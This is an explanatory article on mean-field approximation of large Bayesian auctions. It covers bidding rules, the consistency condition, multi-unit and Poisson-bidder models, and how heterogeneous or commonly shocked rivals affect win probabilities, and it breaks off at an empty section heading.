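# Mean-Field Approximation of Large Bayesian Auctions

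## Auctions with private information and the problem of many bidders

Mean-field approximation is a way of analysing auctions with many bidders. To bid well, a bidder has to predict her rivals' bids, and in principle she needs a separate prediction for each rival. The approximation replaces these predictions with a single belief, the probability distribution of a randomly chosen rival's bid. This belief must be correct, meaning that if every bidder relies on it and bids as well as she can, the resulting bids follow the same distribution. Economists and computer scientists have applied the idea to markets such as online advertising, where many advertisers compete in repeated auctions.

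The auctions are "Bayesian" because each bidder has private information, usually how much the item is worth to her, and assigns probabilities to what she does not know. Game theorists call such a situation a Bayesian game, and a single sealed-bid auction has all the elements of one.

### One auction as a Bayesian game

Suppose a seller offers one item to n bidders. Each submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) begins its survey of auction efficiency with this format, called the first-price sealed-bid auction. A bidder's value v is the most she would pay for the item. Her payoff is v − b if she wins with a bid of b, and zero if she loses. Bidding v would give her a payoff of zero whether she won or lost, so she "shades" her bid, meaning that she bids less than v. Shading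 raises her profit if she wins but lowers her chance of winning. How much she should shade depends on her rivals' bids, which depend on values she cannot see and on how the rivals expect her to bid.

A player's choice depends on what he expects his opponent's payoffs to be, then on what he thinks the opponent expects about his own, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this infinite regress for game theory's slow progress with private information. With n players, each has n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones. For a hundred bidders, that is 99 and 9,801.

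Harsanyi's remedy was to start the game with a lottery that gives each player a type, meaning everything that player privately knows. All the players know the lottery's odds, which are called the common prior. Each player sees only her own type and conditions the prior on it to form beliefs about the others, so one probability distribution replaces the endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs. Harsanyi also offered a second interpretation, in which the players themselves come at random from hypothetical populations containing a mixture of types.

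In most auction models, a bidder's type is her value v. In William Vickrey's 1961 model, every bidder draws her value independently from the same distribution, so she learns nothing about the others' values from her own. This is the usual starting point, although the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), considers independence rare in practice and inappropriate for anything whose resale value matters.

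A strategy assigns a bid to each value a bidder might have, and a strategy profile lists one strategy for each bidder. Given her rivals' strategies, a bidder with value v can calculate her expected payoff from any bid b, which is (v − b) times the probability that b wins. She calculates that probability from her beliefs about her rivals' types, conditional on her own type. The profile is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if no bidder, whatever her value, could raise her expected payoff by bidding differently than her strategy specifies.

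Roughgarden and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1. If both use the same increasing rule s, a bidder with value v can be thought of as choosing a value z to imitate and bidding s(z). She wins if her rival's value is below z, which has probability z, so her expected payoff is (v − s(z))z. In equilibrium, her best choice must be her own value, z = v. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero at that point gives v = (v·s(v))′, and therefore v·s(v) = v²/2, since a bidder with value zero bids zero. Each bidder therefore bids half her value, s(v) = v/2. With n bidders, the same argument leads to s(v) = (n − 1)v/n, so a bidder facing nine rivals bids 90% of her value and one facing ninety-nine bids 99%.

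### Other auction rules

In a second-price auction, as in a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins, but she pays the second-highest bid, so bidders don't need to predict what their rivals will bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 100 and the highest rival bid is 70. Any bid above 70 wins and costs her 70, so bidding less than 100 saves her nothing, and bidding less than 70 loses her the item. If the highest rival bid is 120, she can win only by paying 20 more than the item is worth to her. Bidding her value v is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other whatever her rivals do. Search engines have used second-price rules to sell advertising space.

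Sellers of government debt or electricity auction many identical units. In the simplest version there are k units, each bidder wants one, and the k highest bids win. Under pay-your-bid rules (also called discriminatory or pay-as-bid), each winner pays her own bid. Under uniform-price rules, all winners pay the same price, which may be the lowest winning bid or the highest losing one. When k = 1, the pay-your-bid auction is the first-price auction, and a uniform-price auction that charges the highest losing bid is the second-price auction.

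In Robert Wilson's 1979 model, bidders may want several units, and each submits a demand schedule that gives a price for every quantity. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that a bidder who wants several units has an extra reason to shade her bids, because what she offers for her last unit may affect what she pays for all the earlier ones.

### Why many bidders make the game hard

In the uniform example, having many bidders did not make the problem harder. All bidders draw from the same distribution and use the same rule, so there is only one function to find. When bidders differ, there is a separate function to find for each of them.

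Vickrey solved a case with two unequal bidders in a first-price auction, one with a value uniform between 0 and 1 and the other with a value uniform between 0 and 2. Their equilibrium rules are

s₁(v) = (4/(3v)) · (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4))

s₂(v) = (4/(3v)) · (√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1)

Both bid between 0 and 2/3, but the weaker bidder faces tougher competition and bids more at any given value. With a value of 0.8, she bids about 0.46. The stronger bidder bids about 0.43 with a value of 1, so he loses the item to her even though she values it less.

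Those formulas are awkward, even though the auction is nearly the simplest one with unequal bidders. Finding them requires solving a system of differential equations in which each bidder's rule depends on the other's, and with n different bidders the system has n unknown functions. Roughgarden and colleagues note that the system generally has no closed-form solution, and that most papers have stuck to two bidders and particular distributions. In *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues (2023) note that explicit rules are also typically unknown for auctions with interdependent values, multiple objects or bidders who maximise something other than profit. They also cite a criticism that the standard numerical techniques are inherently unstable.

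Repetition adds a different difficulty, because bidders learn from what has already happened. The usual solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of strategies and beliefs. Bidders start from the prior and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever possible. Each bidder's strategy must be optimal from every point the auction could reach onwards, including points it would never reach if everyone followed the equilibrium strategies.

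In a small example with a known solution, three bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1 compete for two identical items in two successive first-price auctions. Each wants one item, and the seller announces the winning bid after the first round. In equilibrium, a bidder with value v bids v/3 in the first round, when losing still leaves another chance, and v/2 in the second. If the first item sells for 0.2, each loser infers that the winner's value was 0.6 and that the remaining rival's value is lower. They can infer this only because they know the first-round bidding rule. Under a different rule, the same price would lead to different beliefs and perhaps to different bids in the second round.

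This is why one cannot solve the last round first and work backwards, as Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023) point out in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*. A second obstacle is that bids can take any value in a continuous range, so play has to be optimal after infinitely many histories. Their algorithm handles both obstacles approximately, by treating the public beliefs as part of the state of the game and restricting bidders to step functions on a grid, normally of 100 value intervals. For first-price auctions it needed 22 core hours (hours of work by one processor core) with three bidders and two items, 110 with four bidders and three items, and 176 with five bidders and four items. The work splits well across processors, so the waiting time was much shorter. Still, five bidders is not many, and Thoma and colleagues kept the computation that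 small only by forcing bids to increase with value. Otherwise, the number of possible beliefs would have grown exponentially with the size of the grid.

In these sequential auctions, each bidder knows her own value from the start. But Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan (2011), in *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning*, study sponsored search, where advertisers bid repeatedly for places among search results and learn what a click is worth to them partly by winning auctions. A rival's next bid depends on what she has learned from the auctions she has won and on what she believes about everyone else, so a fully rational advertiser would need beliefs about both for every rival.

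Iyer and colleagues object to perfect Bayesian equilibrium in such a market for two reasons. It is intractable, because the number of states to keep track of grows exponentially with the number of bidders and with time. It is also implausible as a description of what bidders do, because it requires each of them to forecast exactly how her competitors will respond to any bid she makes today. Advertisers generally do not even have the complete history of bids, but they do have aggregate information. Google, for instance, offered a bid simulator that used past data to estimate how often an ad would appear, and how many clicks it would get, at a given bid. The industry calls the underlying distribution of competitors' bids a bid landscape.

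The charge of intractability is hard to dispute in general, even if special cases such as the three-bidder example have neat formulas. The charge of implausibility is more debatable, because people might reach an equilibrium by trial and error without ever computing one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes equilibrium theory as primarily about players who have had a chance to learn from experience or to coordinate their expectations. Laboratory experiments give this view some support, because equilibrium theory reliably predicts the direction in which behaviour changes when the environment changes, though inexperienced subjects often make systematic mistakes. But trial and error needs feedback, and an advertiser who sees only a bid landscape can learn to respond to it but has very little from which to learn how a particular competitor reacts to her. This makes the charge of implausibility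 persuasive for sponsored search, although the argument is based on what advertisers can see, not on measurements of how they behave.

### Where the mean-field idea came from

Iyer and colleagues instead have each bidder treat the distribution of rivals' bids as fixed, as though the fluctuations had averaged out. They then check that bidding optimally against that distribution reproduces it. The name "mean-field" comes from physics, where mean-field theory describes a system of very many particles by letting each one respond to the average effect of all the others, on the grounds that no single particle matters much.

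Economists had arrived at a similar idea through the study of competition. In a perfectly competitive market no trader can influence the price, but when the number of traders is finite, each has at least a little influence. In *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, Aumann (1964) modelled a perfectly competitive market with a continuum of traders, as numerous as the points on a line. He proved that the outcomes of price competition are then exactly those in the market's "core", meaning the outcomes that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves. David Schmeidler applied the continuum to games in 1973. He proved that equilibria exist under fairly general conditions, and that if a player's payoff depends on the others only through their aggregate behaviour, there is an equilibrium in which almost nobody needs to randomise.

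Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal added time in 1988 with "anonymous sequential games", dynamic games in which a player cares about how many others take each action, but not who they are. In the mid-2000s, Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions in mathematics and Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines in engineering independently developed a continuous-time theory, which Lasry and Lions named "mean field games". A typical model couples two equations. One describes an individual's best course of action given the population's behaviour, and the other describes how the population evolves when everybody acts that way.

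The auction version has the same two parts. G(b) is the probability that a randomly chosen rival bids at most b. Each bidder chooses her best bid against G, and the consistency condition requires that these best bids, taken across the population, generate G again. Without that condition, G would be only a guess. Harsanyi's prior also replaces many beliefs with one distribution, but that distribution is over types and is fixed before anyone bids, while G changes whenever the bidders change their rules.

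The analogy with physics also has a weakness. A particle responds to an average, but a bidder for a single item loses to the highest-bidding rival, and it is not obvious that a description of a typical rival is enough to predict the highest bid. It may be even less useful when rivals have all heard the same rumour and bid high together, or when they notice her bid and react to it. In some auctions, a bidder who knows only G may choose exactly the bid she would have chosen knowing the whole strategy profile. In others, she may only come close to that bid, by a margin that depends on n, and there may be auctions in which she goes badly wrong however many rivals she has.

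## Replacing all rivals with the bid distribution of one

In a first-price auction for a single item, all a bidder needs to know about her rivals is G, the distribution of one rival's bid, provided that they bid independently of one another. *Auctions* (2015), a textbook chapter on bidding under uncertainty, begins with only one rival. Bonnie values a rare book at $150 and bids against Clyde. She thinks his value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200, and that he bids some fraction of it, 90% on average. These beliefs imply that, for b well below $200, the probability G(b) that he bids at most b is very close to 9b/1600. Bonnie's expected profit from a bid of b is (150 − b)G(b), which is highest at about $75, a bid that wins 42% of the time. Any other beliefs about Clyde that implied the same G would lead her to the same bid.

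Now suppose Bonnie faces nine rivals like Clyde, each bidding independently. She wins with a bid of b only if all nine bid less, which has probability G(b)⁹. Her best bid rises to about $134, and it wins only about 8% of the time.

With n − 1 rivals, the win probability is G(b)^(n−1), and a bidder with value v chooses b to maximise

(v − b) · G(b)^(n−1).

No other bidder's strategy appears in this expression, so she faces an ordinary decision problem with one decision-maker. If G has a density g, her best bid satisfies

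v − b = G(b) / ((n − 1) · g(b)).

The left side is the amount by which she shades. Suppose she raises her bid by a small amount ε. She pays ε more whenever she would have won anyway, which has probability G(b)^(n−1). She also wins some auctions that she would have lost, with probability (n − 1)g(b)G(b)^(n−2)ε, and each is worth v − b to her. At the best bid, the expected cost and gain are equal, which gives the equation. She therefore shades less when she has more rivals, or when their bids are packed closely around hers. Economists also use this equation to infer bidders' values from their bids.

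The power n − 1 comes from multiplying the rivals' separate probabilities, so the formula is wrong if their bids tend to be high or low together. The formula also ignores ties, which have probability zero if G is continuous.

### The consistency condition

Bonnie's belief about Clyde came from introspection, and it could easily be wrong. The consistency condition rules this out, because the bidders' best responses to G must generate G again. Let F be the distribution of values. Stated exactly, a bidding rule β and a distribution G are a mean-field equilibrium if

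- β(v) maximises (v − b)G(b)^(n−1) for every value v, and
- G(b) equals the probability that β(v) is at most b when v comes from F.

Manjrekar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2013), in *A Mean Field Game Approach to Scheduling in Cellular Systems*, use the same two-part definition for a repeated auction in which smartphone apps bid for service from a base station. An app with more data waiting bids more, and the amount waiting depends on the auctions it has won. Bids therefore affect later bids through the amount of data waiting, and G must be a fixed point of the map from the distribution that bidders assume to the one that their bidding generates. Iyer and colleagues define such a map for their advertisers and prove that it has a fixed point.

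### Values uniform between 0 and 1

Suppose n bidders have values uniform between 0 and 1, and each starts with the naive belief that her rivals bid their full values, so G(b) = b. A bidder with value v then maximises (v − b)b^(n−1). The derivative is b^(n−2) · ((n − 1)v − nb), which is positive for bids below (n − 1)v/n and negative for bids above it, so her best bid is (n − 1)v/n. If everybody bids this way, bids are uniform between 0 and (n − 1)/n. Their distribution is therefore G(b) = nb/(n − 1) instead of the assumed G(b) = b, so the naive belief fails the consistency condition.

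Suppose the bidders now adopt this second distribution as their belief. The win probability is b^(n−1) times a constant, which does not affect where the maximum is, so the best bid is still (n − 1)v/n. (There is no point in bidding more than (n − 1)/n, because that bid already wins for certain.) A bidder bids at most b if her value is at most nb/(n − 1), which has probability nb/(n − 1). The belief is therefore correct, and the rule and the distribution form a mean-field equilibrium. One correction is rarely enough to reach an equilibrium, and it was enough here only because the naive belief was already correct up to a constant.

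A bidder with a value of 0.8 would fare as follows.

| Bidders n | G(b) | Her bid | Win probability | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2b | 0.400 | 80% | 0.320 |
| 10 | 10b/9 | 0.720 | 13.4% | 0.0107 |
| 100 | 100b/99 | 0.792 | about 1 in 4 billion | about 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Nearby bids do worse in each row. With two bidders, bidding 0.35 or 0.45 lowers her expected payoff from 0.320 to 0.315. With ten, bidding 0.70 or 0.74 lowers it from 0.0107 to 0.0104 or 0.0103, respectively. With a hundred, bidding 0.790 or 0.794 lowers her already negligible payoff by 3% or 4%, respectively. Consistency can be checked at the median value, 0.5. A bidder with that value bids 0.25, 0.45 or 0.495 when there are two, ten or a hundred bidders, and the formula for G gives a probability of one half at each of those bids.

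The rule (n − 1)v/n is also the Bayes-Nash equilibrium that Roughgarden and colleagues derive by considering a bidder who bids as if she had a different value. The results match because the mean-field payoff equals the expected payoff in the full game for every possible bid. If all the rivals use the same increasing rule β, a bid of b beats a rival whose value is below β⁻¹(b), the value at which the rule prescribes b, so G(b) = F(β⁻¹(b)). Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, write the bidder's expected payoff in the full game as (v − b)F(β⁻¹(b))^(n−1), which is the mean-field payoff in different notation. A bid is therefore optimal against the whole strategy profile exactly when it is optimal against G.

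In this auction, then, mean-field equilibrium is the same thing as symmetric Bayes-Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which all bidders use the same rule. The reduction is exact for two bidders as well as for a hundred. Nor does it miss any asymmetric equilibria, because, as Bichler and colleagues note, the symmetric equilibrium is the only one when all values come independently from the same distribution. For a general F, the equilibrium rule, which Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Auctions with Frictions*, use for their own model, is

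β(v) = v − ∫₀ᵛ (F(y)/F(v))^(n−1) dy.

The replacement does change how much a bidder has to know. Harsanyi's approach assumes that everyone knows F, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Auctions* offers what it considers a more natural justification, in which Bonnie only believes that each opponent's value comes from F, and reaches the same bid. This argument skips a step, because she can't infer her opponents' bids from their values without knowing how they choose their bids. She could work that out by assuming that they reason as she does, but this brings back some of the assumptions she was trying to avoid. If she has a correct belief about G, perhaps from past auctions, she doesn't need to work it out.

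The second-price auction is even simpler because each bidder bids her value whatever G is, so the consistency condition gives G = F. She needs G only to predict her chance of winning and her expected payment. With two bidders and a value of 0.8, she wins 80% of the time and pays 0.4 on average when she wins, the same as in the first-price auction.

### What G does not describe

G is the distribution of one rival's bid, but a bidder for a single item has to beat the highest rival bid, which has the distribution G(b)^(n−1). In the example with ten bidders, half of all bids are below 0.45, so a bid of 0.45 has an even chance of beating any particular rival but only a 1 in 512 chance of beating all nine. The median of the highest rival bid is about 0.83.

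Data from past auctions can be confusing because sellers often publish only winning bids. A winning bid is the highest of all n bids, so its distribution is G(b)ⁿ, whereas a bidder has to beat only n − 1 rivals and wins with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. In *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022), bidders start from a belief about the average winning bid, use it to form beliefs about individual bids, and then use those to form beliefs about the highest of n − 1 bids. For example, with ten bidders using the uniform-values rule, 10.7% of winning bids are below 0.72. The tenth root of 0.107 is 0.8, so G(0.72) is 0.8 and a bid of 0.72 wins with probability 0.8⁹, or 13.4%. A bidder who used the 10.7% directly would underestimate her chance of winning by a fifth.

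To choose a single bid, a bidder needs only the distribution of the highest rival bid. G is still useful because the consistency condition concerns individual bids, and because G can be adapted to a different number of rivals or units. Adapting the distribution of the highest bid would require first recovering G from it.

The bids that rivals actually make on a given day also differ from G. With nine rivals, the expected share bidding at most 0.72 is 80%, but the actual share must be a multiple of one ninth, and its standard deviation is 13 percentage points. With ninety-nine rivals and a bid at the same point in the distribution, the standard deviation is 4 percentage points. The exact formula depends on this randomness, because a bidder wins a single item only on days when the actual share of rivals below her bid is 100%.

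Finally, despite the name "mean-field", a bidder needs to know the distribution of a rival's bid, not just its average, to choose her own bid. Suppose a bidder with a value of 0.8 has one rival, whose bid is uniform between 0 and 1. Her expected payoff is (0.8 − b)b, so she should bid 0.4, which gives her 0.16. If the rival's bid is instead uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the average is still 0.5, but a bid of 0.4 never wins. Her best bid is now 0.6, which always wins and gives her 0.2.

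### Several units and an unknown number of rivals

Suppose the seller has k identical units and each bidder wants one. A bid of b now wins if at most k − 1 rivals bid more. Each rival does so independently with probability 1 − G(b), so the number who do has a binomial distribution, and the win probability is

Σ C(n − 1, j) · (1 − G(b))^j · G(b)^(n−1−j), summed over j from 0 to k − 1.

Here C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j rivals out of n − 1. When k = 1, only the j = 0 term remains, which is G(b)^(n−1). Against nine rivals, a bid higher than 80% of the distribution has a 13% chance of winning a single item and a 74% chance of winning one of three units.

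If winners pay their own bids, a bidder maximises v − b times this probability, and the consistency condition is the same as before. The reduction is still exact, but the bidding rule may change. With three bidders, two units and uniform values, the bid is v(3 − 2v)/(6 − 3v), which is no longer a fixed fraction of the value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.31, compared with 0.53 if there were only one unit.

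Bidders often do not know how many rivals they have. Lauermann and Speit (2023) point out in *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* that eBay does not disclose how many people are waiting to bid in the last seconds. In company sales, the number of potential bidders can far exceed the number who bid. Lauermann and Wolinsky mention the sale of Blount, in which the seller's side contacted 65 potential buyers, 28 signed confidentiality agreements and 2 submitted bids.

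Both papers assume that the number of bidders has a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when there are many opportunities and each is unlikely to produce one. If the number of rivals is Poisson with mean L, the probability of exactly j rivals is e^(−L)L^j/j!, and the probability of beating all j is G(b)^j. Multiplying these and adding up over all j gives a win probability of

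exp(−L(1 − G(b))).

A quicker derivation counts the rivals who bid more than b. Their number is Poisson with mean L(1 − G(b)), and the formula is the probability that this number is zero. With k units, it becomes the probability that the number is less than k.

A bid above 80% of the distribution wins with probability 16.5% when the bidder expects nine rivals, compared with 13.4% when there are exactly nine. The uncertainty helps her because she sometimes faces fewer rivals, and she bids less for the same reason. Lauermann and Wolinsky show that her equilibrium bid is a weighted average of the bids she would make if she knew the number of rivals, where the weight on each number is its probability given that she wins. With uniform values, her bid is v − (1 − e^(−Lv))/L, where L is the expected number of rivals. A bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.25 when she expects one rival, 0.69 when she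 expects nine and 0.79 when she expects ninety-nine. If she knew these numbers were exact, she would bid 0.40, 0.72 and 0.792.

In the formula, L must be the mean number of rivals from the point of view of someone who is already in the auction. With most distributions of the number of bidders, a participant should have different beliefs about that number than an outsider. *Random-Player Games* (Milchtaich, 2004) gives an extreme example in which a game has either one player or a million, with equal probability. A player in the game should think it a million times more likely that she is in the large one, because it has a million times as many places for her to occupy. In general, the probability that a participant assigns to having n − 1 rivals is proportional to n times the outsider's probability of n players. If an auction is equally likely to have two bidders or ten, an outsider expects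 six bidders in total, but a participant expects about 7.7 rivals.

With a Poisson distribution, the distortion disappears. Multiplying e^(−L)Lⁿ/n! by n and dividing by the mean L gives e^(−L)L^(n−1)/(n − 1)!, which is the outsider's probability of n − 1 players. A participant's belief about the number of other bidders is therefore identical to an outsider's belief about the number of all bidders. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, calls this property environmental equivalence. Intuitively, if a great many people might turn up, each independently and with a small probability, one person's arrival is no evidence about anyone else's. Milchtaich shows that the Poisson is the only distribution of the number of players for which these two beliefs are identical. This property makes the Poisson convenient, but it suits a website that strangers visit independently better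 than an auction where the seller invites everyone on a short list, or where a news story attracts many bidders at once.

### Where approximation enters

The formulas so far are exact. The first approximation is to have a bidder treat G as the actual list of her rivals' bids. This would fail badly in an auction for one item, because a bidder at the 80th percentile of the distribution would conclude that a fifth of her rivals always outbid her and that she can never win.

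The approximation is much more reasonable when there are many units. Suppose there are enough units for 30% of the bidders. If actual bids matched G perfectly, bids above its 70th percentile would win and the rest would lose. In reality, a bid at the 80th percentile wins 74% of the time with ten bidders and three units, and 99% with a hundred bidders and thirty units. A bid at the 70th percentile wins only about half the time however large the market is, but the range of bids whose success is in doubt narrows as the market grows. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) proves for a class of sequential auctions that the most a bidder could gain by abandoning her mean-field strategy shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

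A bidder may also ignore her own effect on the market. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* (2025) models buyers who bid in several first-price auctions at once. It assumes a continuum of buyers, so a change in one buyer's bid does not move the clearing price in any auction. With a finite number of buyers, it sometimes does. For example, if all winners pay the lowest winning bid, the bidder who made that bid sets the price for everyone. In repeated auctions, the effect can be delayed. An advertiser who outbids a rival today may change how the rival bids tomorrow, because the rival has more money left to spend or has not learned what a click is worth.

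The remaining approximation is that G stays the same over time. Iyer and colleagues observe that advertisers already assume this, at least for a limited period, when they rely on bid landscapes, which use past bids to predict future ones. The assumption is riskier just before a holiday or after a change in the auction's rules, when even a G that satisfies the consistency condition may describe rivals' bids poorly. Manjrekar and colleagues state that their definition does not require a market to converge to the equilibrium distribution from wherever it starts.

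Iyer and colleagues suggest that mean-field equilibrium may be useful even when there are few bidders, because it reflects the information bidders have. But this does not show that bidders lose little by bidding as it predicts. An advertiser with only two competitors might profit from studying each of them, even if her tools make that difficult.

### Three meanings of "large"

Researchers describe very different auctions as large, and what happens as n grows depends on which kind they mean.

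In one kind of large auction, more and more people bid for a single item. The win probability G(b)^(n−1) is exact for any number of bidders, so adding bidders doesn't improve the approximation. It only increases competition, and as Lauermann and Wolinsky note, each bidder's bid approaches her value. In the uniform example, the winner's average profit is 1/(n + 1), or about 0.01 with a hundred bidders. Individual bids don't average out, because the result still depends on the one or two highest.

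In another kind of large auction, the supply grows with the number of bidders, so the fraction who can win stays roughly constant. Averaging helps here because the cut-off becomes predictable. Suppose again that there are units for 30% of the bidders, that values are uniform and that winners pay their own bids. In the limit with a continuum of bidders, everyone with a value above 0.7 bids 0.7 and wins. *Analyzing the Economic Impact of Decentralization on Users* proves a similar result for its auctions, where each winner pays her own bid but all winners end up paying the same price.

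The exact binomial formula shows how accurate this limit is for a finite number of bidders. With ten bidders and three units, a bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.64, for an expected payoff of 0.116. If she instead bids 0.70 while her rivals follow the exact rule, she wins for certain but earns only 0.100. With a hundred bidders and thirty units, her exact bid is just under 0.70, so she can treat the cut-off as given.

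The third kind consists of many small auctions among bidders from a large population. If the market has n bidders and each auction has m, the probability of winning one item is G(b)^(m−1), and m need not grow with n. In the model of Manjrekar and colleagues, apps move at random between cells of the phone network at every step, and each cell always contains the same number of apps. Competition in each auction therefore stays the same as the market grows. If a million bidders with uniform values are randomly paired, each pair for a single first-price auction, they still bid half their values.

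A large population helps here because bidders seldom meet again. If 10,000 bidders are randomly assigned to auctions of ten, a bidder faces any particular rival less than once in a thousand auctions. As Manjrekar and colleagues explain, the bidders in a small group are then unlikely to have influenced one another through earlier auctions, so it is reasonable to treat their bids as independent.

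## Independence and exchangeability of rivals' bids

Besides independence between rivals' bids, the formula G(b)^(n−1) assumes that those bids are independent of the bidder's own type, and that rivals are interchangeable, so that the same G describes each of them. These premises can fail even when values are private, meaning that nothing a rival knows would change what the item is worth to her. (If it would, she also has to worry about the winner's curse.)

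Suppose a bidder has ten rivals and is considering a bid of b. On average, each rival bids less than b with probability 0.7. If the rivals are alike and independent, b wins with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%.

But she may know that five of her ten rivals are weak and each bid less than b with probability 0.9, while the other five are strong and each bid less than b with probability 0.5. A bid of b then wins with probability 0.9⁵ × 0.5⁵, or 1.8%. Or the ten rivals may be alike but subject to a common shock. Suppose each bids less than b with probability 0.9 on quiet days and 0.5 on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. Then b wins 17.5% of the time. In every case, the average probability that a rival bids less than b is 0.7.

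The table also shows her chance of winning when there are several units and each bidder wants one.

| Rivals | 10 rivals, 1 unit | 10 rivals, 4 units | 1,000 rivals, 400 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike and independent | 2.8% | 65% | almost 100% |
| Half weak, half strong | 1.8% | 66% | almost 100% |
| Common shock | 17.5% | 58% | 50% |

### Rivals who differ

For a single item, treating all rivals as average overstates the win probability when independent rivals differ. One weak and one strong rival both bid less than b with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, whereas two average rivals do so with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With five such pairs, the probabilities are 1.8% and 2.8%, a larger relative difference. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which implies that nonnegative numbers with a given average have the largest product when they are all equal.

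If the two probabilities are 0.7 + ε and 0.7 − ε, their product is 0.49 − ε². The terms proportional to ε cancel, so small differences between rivals have little effect. Tembine (2018), in *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games*, applies the same cancellation to any smooth quantity that treats all bidders symmetrically, such as the seller's revenue. For any number of bidders, replacing each bidder's value distribution with the average one changes revenue only by an amount of order ε², where ε is now the largest gap between any bidder's distribution and the average. But the approximation is accurate only when ε is small. In the ten-rival example, the true win probability is 10% below the estimate when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and 35% below when they are 0.9 and 0.5.

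Tembine also recommends the average as an approximation to the bidders' own rules, but the argument for this is weaker because a bidder's own distribution affects her rule differently from her rivals' distributions. In Vickrey's auction with two unequal bidders, their rules differ by an amount roughly proportional to ε when ε is small.

If she can see which rivals are strong, the remedy is to keep a separate distribution for each group. Game theorists call such a setting semi-anonymous. In the version that Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Supplementary Appendix to “Strategy-proofness in the Large*, describe, the rules may treat groups differently, and participants cannot lie about which group they belong to. One can also assume that types within each group are independent draws from the same distribution. If group h has n_h members and bid distribution G_h, a bidder in group g wins a single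 item with probability

G_g(b)^(n_g − 1) × the product of G_h(b)^(n_h) over all other groups h.

This is exact and gives 1.8% in the example. Past bids also remain informative. *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’* (2015) takes the usual inference from a sample to a population and extends it to cases where people are interchangeable within groups but not between them.

Dividing bidders into groups requires finding a separate bidding rule for each group. This is manageable with two groups, but putting every bidder in a separate group brings back the full game. Grouping also leaves fewer past bids for estimating each distribution, and it does not help with common shocks. Kalai shows in *Large Robust Games* that equilibria of games with many semi-anonymous players survive changes in the order of play and in what players learn about each other, but his result for one-shot Bayesian games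 requires independent types.

A dominant bidder is not exchangeable with the other bidders, so it forms a group of its own. Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, studied 495 contracts for sealing road surfaces in Minnesota and the Dakotas, which went to the lowest bidder. The largest firm, Astech, had 21% of the market and bid on 67% of the contracts. The most common number of bids on a contract was three, so a small firm often had Astech as one of only two rivals. Adding small firms to such a market would not make Astech more like an average rival.

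If D is the dominant bidder's bid distribution and G is that of each other bidder, then in an auction for one item, a small bidder who bids b wins with probability G(b)^(n−2)D(b), while the dominant bidder wins with probability G(b)^(n−1) at the same bid. The equilibrium then needs two bidding rules and two consistency conditions. In the ten-rival example, suppose one dominant rival bids less than b with probability 0.2 and each of the other nine does so with probability 0.756. The average probability is still 0.7, but a bid of b wins only 1.6% of the time. In repeated auctions, a dominant bidder may also react to what a particular small rival did last time, which no fixed D can capture.

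With many units, differences between independent rivals largely average out. In the last column of the table, she wins if at most 399 of her 1,000 rivals bid more than b. The expected number is 300 whether the rivals are all alike or half weak and half strong, and the standard deviation is only 13 or 14. With a single item, the differences don't average out, and adding rivals increases the proportional error. With twenty rivals, ten weak and ten strong, the true win probability would be less than half the estimate.

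### Rivals who share a shock

With a common shock, the error for a single item runs in the other direction, and the average understates her chance of winning. A bid of b wins with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, on quiet days and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%, on busy days. These average 17.5%, about six times the 2.8% she would calculate with ten average rivals. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of an upward-bending curve at several points is at least its height at the average point. The curve p¹⁰ bends upwards steeply, so her chances improve far more on quiet days than they worsen on busy ones. Of the auctions she wins with a bid of b, 99.7% are on quiet days.

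Adding rivals does not solve this problem, because a large market averages out differences particular to each rival but not something that affects them all. With twenty rivals, b wins 6.1% of the time, 76 times the estimate of 0.08%. With 1,000 rivals and 400 units, the share of rivals bidding more than b is predictable on each kind of day, at about 10% on quiet days and 50% on busy days, but it is hardly ever near the average of 30%. She therefore wins almost every time on quiet days and almost never on busy days.

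A wrong win probability can still lead to the right bid. Suppose there is one item, all eleven bidders know whether the day is busy or quiet, and their values are uniform between 0 and 1.1 on busy days and between 0 and 0.611 on quiet days. In equilibrium they bid 10/11 of their values, so bids are uniform between 0 and 1 on busy days and between 0 and 0.556 on quiet days. A bid of 0.5 therefore beats a given rival with probability 0.5 on busy days and 0.9 on quiet days, as in the example.

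Now suppose one bidder ignores the kind of day and uses the average G. If her value is 0.55, she still bids 0.5, which is correct, because in this range the average G and the two distributions it averages are all proportional to b and so give the same bid. But if her value is 0.8, which can happen only on a busy day, she bids 0.636 when she should bid 0.727, which reduces her expected payoff by 41%.

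### What exchangeability implies

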